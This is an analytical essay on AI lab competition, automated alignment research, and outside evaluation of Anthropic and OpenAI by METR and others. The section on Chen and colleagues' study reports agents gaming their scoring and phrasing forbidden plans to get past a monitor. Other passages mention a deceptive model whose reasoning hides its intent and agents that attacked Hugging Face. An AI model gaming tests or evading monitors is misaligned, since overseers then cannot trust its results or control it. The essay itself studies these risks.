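In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. People who want a careful builder to win, whoever it is, should be willing to make such a promise. But OpenAI's leaders would have decided which rivals qualified, and the founders of competing laboratories presumably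 didn't think OpenAI was careful enough to deserve their help.

### Research that needs frontier models

In his essay *The Checklist*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman writes that the company's safety work depends largely on "our access to frontier technology". He therefore treats a botched training run or a shortage of computing power as a threat to safety research as well as to the business.

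Some findings require very capable models. With the models of 2020, nobody could have watched 1,200 agents organise an attack, and OpenAI had to build Astra, or something like it, to discover how little Astra's written reasoning reveals. Other work needs much less capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that researchers without access to strong AI can still build good benchmarks, identify dead ends and develop protections early. They cite the internet as a warning, because the designers of its first protocols paid little attention to security and it has been harder to secure ever since.

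Researchers who need a frontier model may only need to test one that someone else has trained, which they can do if the owner allows it. The need for a frontier model therefore justifies building one only when the research requires something the owner won't share, such as an unfinished version of the model or its training data.

Amodei has compared slowing down in 2023 to study the risks of that year's models with running experiments on bacteria to learn human psychology, which causes trouble for this premise. If researchers could learn so little from those models, safety research was a weak reason for building them, and if they could learn a lot, more time with the models would have been useful. Bowman probably has the best reply, which is that a laboratory that hadn't kept up in 2023 would not have had the models worth studying in 2026. That is reasonable, but it means Anthropic competed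 for years mainly to secure its place in later research.

### Influence over rivals and governments

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt its safety techniques once it publishes them. Rivals also have a reason to copy its good practices, because those practices attract good employees. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

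This is plausible, but the evidence is his account of his own company. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices even if they don't care about them, so rivals may get a false impression. In 2023 Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* described its approach as "show, don't tell", focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research. Matuschak asked why other laboratories would pay attention.

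A better test came in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. People without a frontier company had been calling for a slowdown since 2023 and had never received such a response. This is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for taking part in frontier development. But Romero also notes that the timing was favorable. A run of hacking incidents had made the danger visible, and a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, so OpenAI might have accepted outside evaluators soon anyway.

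Governments were harder to persuade. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Later that month, the White House and several companies signed an accord that, by Amodei's account, recommended steps similar to his. The United States also set up an incident hotline with China. Amodei may have contributed to both, although the attacks on real companies gave officials other reasons to act.

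To judge whether safety practices spread through example, an outsider would want to know when each company adopted a practice, what else was happening at the time and whether the practice was a burden to the company. The evidence would be strong if rivals copied a burdensome practice without pressure from a regulator or scandal, and weak if every company adopted a practice in the week after a disaster.

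### When joining the race reduces risk

Amodei acknowledges the main cost. His strategy works better for a leading company, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". A simple formula shows how this cost could cancel the benefits:

reduction in risk from joining = q(R − C) + (1 − q)i − s

Here R is the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds powerful AI first, C is the risk if the new company does, and q is the chance that the new company gets there first. The new company's example lowers the rivals' risk by i, and its presence speeds everyone up, which adds a risk of s. The last term corresponds to a·h in the earlier sum.

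Suppose R is 20%, C is 12%, q is 25% and i is 2 percentage points. The benefits come to 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 points. If the company's presence adds 3 points of risk by hurrying others, joining lowers the overall risk by half a point, but if it adds 5, joining raises the risk by 1.5 points. If the company is wrong about how careful it is and C is really 20%, the benefits fall to 1.5 points and joining raises the risk in both cases.

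Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for leading. A follower that will never get there first might lower the total risk by 1.5 points by improving its rivals' conduct and raise it by only 0.5 points by hurrying them. The net reduction of 1 point is larger than the leader's in the first example.

The value of s is hard to establish. The best evidence would be internal documents in which a rival explains why it raised its budget or brought forward a launch. The emails from Musk's lawsuit are of this kind, and they suggest that DeepMind's lead was a major reason OpenAI was founded. For Anthropic, outsiders mostly have release dates and investment figures, and investment would probably have risen anyway. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has led others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt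 better safety practices. If even Anthropic's own practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, the improvement in safety practices does not make up for the added racing.

A defender of Anthropic can answer that by the time a company decides whether to join, several others are already racing, so one more adds little speed. This reply gets stronger the later a company enters, so it would justify the tenth company's entry better than the second's, even if the tenth was no more careful.

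### Why every laboratory can make the argument

Hendrycks and Mazeika object that any team can justify racing by claiming to have the purest motives. The founders of OpenAI could claim purer motives than Google, and the founders of later laboratories could claim purer motives than OpenAI. If four companies each claim to be more careful than the other three, at most one is right, though all four may be sincere.

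Honest mistakes alone would lead some teams to claim that they are more careful than others. The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If many equally careful teams each judge their own advantage with some error, the team that most overrates itself may well start a company by mistake.

An outsider learns almost nothing about whether a company is careful from hearing it make this argument, because a careless founder who believed it would use the same words. The laboratories are right that abstaining has a downside if all the careful people do it, and Amodei says that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. These are reasons for a careful company to take part, but they give outsiders no way to check whether a particular company is careful. Advance commitments are more useful for that. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a rival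 was at least specific enough for outsiders to ask whether OpenAI had kept it.

### AI that does alignment research

Many people at the laboratories now hope that AI will do much of the safety research. If it can, a company with the best models might make faster progress on safety than all the human researchers who stayed out of the race. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence so far. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

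The researchers chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a method, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing how it performed. Once an automatic monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agent tried again.

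The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had covered on each safety benchmark:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 give 0.17, compared with an ordinary average of 0.34, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. It did not reject methods that made the model more capable, so part of a safety gain could still come from general ability.

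The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversation, the treated models did better in almost every case. But the methods didn't eliminate the faults. In two partial experiments on sycophancy, for instance, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

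#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for the same benchmarks. The humans submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Running five agents for that long would cost about $130 in model fees, not counting the computers used for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost up to $1,200.

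Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had one attempt and could not run any experiments, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved every safety benchmark without a significant loss of capability, a problem a researcher might have noticed and fixed after a single test. Picking the best of many noisy results also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would score about 5 points above the average by luck. Researchers at frontier laboratories, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas.

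Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human's proposal as a first direction in 30 runs and let them choose their own in another 30, and the results were similar. But the agents still depended heavily on people, who had chosen the faults, built the benchmarks and written the research that the agents read. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed a single approach based on published work.

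Chen and colleagues found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that copied the format of a test, or described a forbidden plan in a way meant to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods were included in the reported results. However, the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

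#### From small models to a frontier model

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was trying to improve the model's Petri score, so that score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

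The study also helps in judging whether safety research needs frontier models. The main experiments used a model available to Anthropic's customers and small models that anyone can download, and Chen and colleagues published their code, so outside researchers could repeat much of the work without building anything new. Only Anthropic could run the last test, which required the company's unfinished model.

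These results may not extend to faults that nobody can measure yet, because the agents improved by trying many ideas against a score. If a fault is unknown, very rare or visible only after days of work, there may be no score to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### The same ability that people fear

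In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Such a system could work on alignment or on making AI more capable, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study show how small the difference might be. They read papers, proposed training methods, ran experiments and built on what worked. If the tests had measured programming ability instead of deception, the same routine would have been capabilities research.

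This could start the process that many safety researchers fear most, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than people can follow. The laboratories therefore plan to use this dangerous ability to deal with the danger before it becomes uncontrollable.

The plan works only if automation speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose that at today's pace safety researchers need five more years and dangerous AI is three years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the safety work takes six months and dangerous AI arrives in just under four months, so dangerous AI still comes first and governments have far less time to react. If safety research becomes twenty times as fast and capabilities research only ten, the safety work finishes about two and a half weeks before dangerous AI arrives. Chen and colleagues suspect that automation may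 instead help capabilities research more, because its results are easier to measure than those in the harder parts of alignment.

### Amodei's change of view

Amodei now wants to slow this process down. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

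He also thinks extra time is more valuable now because researchers can learn so much from current models. He believes another year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time to fix operational weaknesses, improve alignment and interpretability, and develop better tests. Companies would keep training models, but a model that reached a certain level of ability might have to pass specific safety checks before going further.

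He has changed his advice about speed, but he still thinks that careful companies should build AI and that a complete stop would be a mistake. Critics can fairly ask why someone who thought 2023 was too early to slow down should be trusted to know when it is too late. His answer depends on the bacteria comparison and on the assumption that people could have done little to prepare in those years.

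In November he proposed limiting AI's role in building its successors by requiring frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it won't use such a model for research aimed at improving capabilities. If the company may still use the model for alignment in that time, safety research gets a head start. But someone has to decide which projects count as safety research, and many could also count as capabilities research.

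### People who would stop building

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the waiting period but thinks it falls far short. A model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where he works, predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delay would be about two weeks. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

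He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. This is less absolute than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban. He also accepts part of the laboratories' argument, since he too would rather build AI than let China build it first.

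Lifland rejects the assumption about how much can be done in the time available. He thinks that making the risk very low would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei would presumably reply that careful companies can achieve a lot in a year or two, especially with AI's help. Lifland has already allowed for that help and still doubts they can, calling the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous".

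Chen and colleagues' results should shift Lifland's view a little, since their agents did useful alignment work cheaply and within days. But the agents worked on faults that people already knew how to measure. Lifland wants high confidence that a superintelligent system would be safe, and nobody has a benchmark for that.

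## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Shoppers can check the cloth of a coat before they buy it, and they find out whether a tin of soup is any good when they eat it. Other qualities stay hidden even after the purchase. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these "credence qualities", because buyers have to take them on trust. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. A patient recovers just as well whether the appendix was healthy or diseased, so the recovery doesn't show whether the operation was necessary. The problem is worse when the expert who diagnoses the fault also sells the remedy.

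AI laboratories tell the public how serious the danger is and how much their work reduces it. If no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the work prevented one. Suppose a research programme either halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% or does nothing, and an outsider considers both equally likely. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the programme works and 82% if it doesn't, so ten such years should raise the outsider's confidence in the programme only from 50% to about 53%.

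Outside evaluators could give a second opinion on AI research, much as a second doctor can re-examine a patient's tissue sample, if the laboratories show them enough.

### What the public sees and what stays inside

Outsiders can read a laboratory's papers and system cards and try the models it sells. They usually can't see its unreleased models, failed experiments, training methods, computing budget, or internal arguments about whether a result is worrying. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. Employees were using unreleased models in their research while outsiders were judging the company by older ones.

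A laboratory can also mislead people by choosing which true results to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effective safety method passes 80% of tests and a useless one passes 40%. A laboratory runs ten tests of a method, which passes four, and publishes only those four. An outsider who began with an open mind could reach very different conclusions:

| What the outsider knows | Probability that the method works |
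|---|---|
| Four successes, with no sign of any other tests | 94% |
| Four successes, chosen by the laboratory from ten tests | 62% |
| All ten results, with four successes and six failures | 2% |

A laboratory's published results can mislead even when every number is correct and nobody intends to deceive, because staff have more reason to write up a success than a failure.

In a milder case, Anthropic told the public in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, the non-profit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the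 private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned this in November, and only because Anthropic had let METR compare the two versions of the report.

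### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report's list of what the researchers could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and training efficiency, staff surveys, headcounts and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so its findings depend on records and conversations.

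Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

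That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period before late 2025 might also make the later growth look faster than it was. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on research that has no clear right answer.

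Including unreleased models noticeably raised the estimate of acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

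METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 2 times as fast as before, AI is adding progress equal to 80% of the old rate. At 1.3 times, AI adds only 24%, and at 3 times, it adds 160%. METR also saw no strong sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

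### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate which findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that the public must now rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

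Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who responded for the company, wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right choice. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

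The safety argument for redaction is reasonable, because a report that taught other laboratories how to automate research would make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, the harm a·h in the earlier sum. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more for a given passage without reading it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as a common dispute, because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be important for assessing risk.

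It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. A finding that its models were improving twice as fast might alarm regulators, but it might also please investors.

Critics complained that the public had received a conclusion without most of the evidence. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic of runaway AI progress who thought the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is far more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if METR could not otherwise have published the report. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic.

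A less drastic option would be to let a second team, with no ties to METR or Anthropic, read the full report. That team could say whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redacted passage would have helped a rival. Laboratories may worry that every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near misses.

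### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

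METR has been open about some of these problems. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the Anthropic report received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. Under METR's new rules, that person would have to withdraw from the project. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models), according to its *Featured Research* page.

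Companies probably have more influence over outside evaluators by controlling access to models than they would by giving them money. METR can't study unreleased models if the companies stop cooperating, so it has a reason not to upset them, even if nobody mentions this.

Still, METR's record is some evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR objected to the size, wording and framing of a staff survey, and said the report's argument had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have written this, or the later criticism of the August report. But in these cases METR had found weak arguments, and nobody yet knows what it would do if it found something that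 could stop the share sale.

Formal rights are also a poor guide to how much a company will hide, as METR's work with Anthropic shows:

| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part | Made no redactions |
| Report on research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact anything non-public | Removed most of the most informative evidence |
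| Embedded team, announced in October 2026 | Systems similar to those of the company's own risk assessors | Redact narrow categories, with no veto | Too early to say |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the most restrictive terms, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had read only one document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic made far more use of a weaker redaction right once METR had seen material worth withholding.

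### When a laboratory measures itself

Companies also publish their own measurements. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" while people supervise. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

Rater error could distort the index substantially. If the rater recognised every case in which Claude led the work but also mistook 13% of the other cases for Claude's, a true share of 15% would appear as 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.13, or about 26%. A fixed error of that size can't explain the rise, because the index would then have been at least 13% in February. The error would have to have grown over the same six months, perhaps because newer models produce work that looks more independent than it is. Outside evaluators could check this by rating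 a random sample of the work without knowing the model's answers.

Even a perfect index would measure something different from what METR assessed. METR found that AI mainly assists people and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks and still have little effect on the few that matter most. Progress could also speed up greatly while people still lead every task.

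Employees' impressions are a weaker kind of self-measurement. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. An engineer can write an experiment in minutes and then wait days for the training run. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the total time would halve.

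People can even be wrong about whether AI helps at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had saved 20% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer with them. Today's models are much better, so the result is weak evidence about current productivity, but it is a good reason to distrust the polls.

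OpenAI soon published a study of its own progress. According to Mother Jones, it contained richer data than METR's public report and found only a small increase in the rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Many OpenAI employees were nevertheless using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The two companies may really differ, or the difference may come from the measures. OpenAI chose what to measure and publish, but other people could at least examine its data, whereas METR's report gave them an independent judgment with little of the evidence behind it.

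### Who gets in, and on whose terms

Access has improved quickly. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR said the companies could decide which non-public evidence it published but had no editorial control.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the first of the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised had started work. These evaluators have nearly the same access as employees. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to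 the evaluators as they would to colleagues. METR may publish without Anthropic's permission and publicly dispute redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

McCandlish says the November report began well before this arrangement and is separate from it, so its heavy redactions don't mean the new terms have failed. They still show how much may depend on what counts as a narrow category. A rule protecting "model architecture" could cover a few technical details or most explanations of why a model improved.

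Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will get more information and be able to publish without approval. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although CNA reports that Anthropic had become more open by October.

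In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on developers publishing their own safety plans and reporting serious incidents to the state. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors. The register would help outsiders find out who an auditor is, but a company could still choose whichever auditor it preferred.

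The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, protect them from attack and report serious incidents, as Tom's Hardware explains in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the source code. But the law mainly covers models on the European market, so it usually wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

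| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What the company must show | Start | Research or released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what its own risk assessors see | October 2026 | Both |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Promised access close to an employee's | Promised in September 2026 | Both, if it matches Anthropic |
| White House accord | The company | Whatever it agrees with its auditor | Signed in September 2026 | Depends on the agreement |
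| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, since it relies mainly on reports to the state | Safety plans and serious incidents | January 2027 | Mainly frontier models |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents and, on request, the model and its code | Enforceable since August 2026 | Mainly models on the market |

The voluntary arrangements give evaluators the most access to research, which outsiders know least about, but the company chooses the evaluator and can end the arrangement. The EU can require access, but mostly to models already available to customers. Neither guarantees that an independent person will see a dangerous unreleased model in time.

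Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside large banks. American law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The bank can't choose or dismiss them, and regulators can order it to change its practices. METR has none of these powers. If it finds something alarming at Anthropic, it can publish a warning, but it depends on others to act.

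METR is more open in one respect than bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, so depositors have to trust a verdict they may never read. Examiners also don't always act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's review the following month. If METR gets more access but no one can act on its findings, the public could learn about problems that still don't get fixed.

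### What full access would leave unknown

If Anthropic let METR read and publish everything, outsiders would know much more about b, the benefit of a project if developers use the result, and m, the hazard of its experiments. They could count the failed tests and see whether staff had ignored warnings and whether a safety method ever reached a product.

Outside evaluators would learn less about what would have happened without the project. Anthropic's files can't show whether OpenAI would have found the same technique in time, or whether Google hurried because of Anthropic. An evaluator with access to several laboratories could look in the rivals' documents, but each company would have to let the evaluator use its secrets in a report about a competitor.

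People would still disagree about the evidence. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own employees did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Members of the US biosecurity board disagreed after reading the same bird flu manuscript.

Anthropic says its aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. That would be a large improvement, but the company may not understand its own systems very well. OpenAI's staff were slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and an evaluator who saw only the same alerts might have been just as slow.

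## What a laboratory's costly decisions reveal

Outsiders who can't see a laboratory's files can still watch whether it will give up money, staff or time for safety. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where he asked what employers could learn from a degree if studying didn't make people better at their jobs.

In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 units to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education y costs the less able worker y in money and effort, and the able worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least a required amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement earns a worker 1 extra unit. The less able worker won't meet it if y* is above 1, and the able worker will if y* is below 2, so any requirement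 between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. Below 1 everyone meets it, and above 2 nobody does, so in both cases the employer learns nothing.

Even a very costly step distinguishes a careful laboratory from a reckless one only if it is worth taking for the careful one but not for the reckless one. Delaying a model probably costs both about the same in lost sales, but the careful laboratory also values the reduction in risk. If investors or politicians reward the delay generously, the reckless laboratory may delay too.

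Suppose an outsider thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be careful or reckless. If 60% of careful laboratories and 40% of reckless ones would take a step, seeing the laboratory take it raises the chance that it is careful to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 60%. If only 5% of reckless ones would take the step, the chance rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.05), or 92%. Careful laboratories behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how willing reckless ones are to take the step.

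### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions in 2026 that outsiders could treat as signals, and each has a less flattering explanation.

| Date | Decision | Cost to the company | Favourable reading | Unfavourable reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Some credibility | It was honest about what it would do | It escaped a promise that was about to matter |
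| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | It put repairs before speed | It should have made the repairs before the July attack |
| August | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Several weeks of that training | It acted on what its reviews had found | Its earlier checks were too weak |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | More training time and a major release | It held back a deceptive model | The model was too unreliable to sell |
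| November | Anthropic postpones its next model | At least six weeks | It acted before anything went wrong | Outsiders can't check the dates |

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this promise when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. According to Daily Sabah, the new version has two columns, one for what Anthropic will refuse to do even if other companies do it, and one for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone.

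A reckless company can pledge to pause as easily as a careful one, because the pledge requires little until the time comes to keep it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge is harder to interpret. The company was at least candid, since one that never meant to keep the promise could have left it in place and broken it later. But Anthropic withdrew it as its models were getting stronger, when outsiders most needed it. Nine months later the company delayed a model anyway, so the lack of a pledge was a poor guide to what it would do.

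OpenAI paused some training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

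A pause like this may be a sign of caution or of earlier carelessness. In a hypothetical group of 100 careful and 100 reckless laboratories, 10 of the careful ones and 50 of the reckless ones have a serious accident in a given year. Nine of those 10 careful laboratories then pause, but only 15 of the 50 reckless ones do. Someone who hears only that a laboratory paused after an accident should lower their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to 38% (9 in 24). Someone who already knew about the accident should have been at 17% (10 in 60), so the pause should raise their estimate to 38%. People who praised OpenAI for pausing and people who blamed it for needing to could both have been reasoning correctly.

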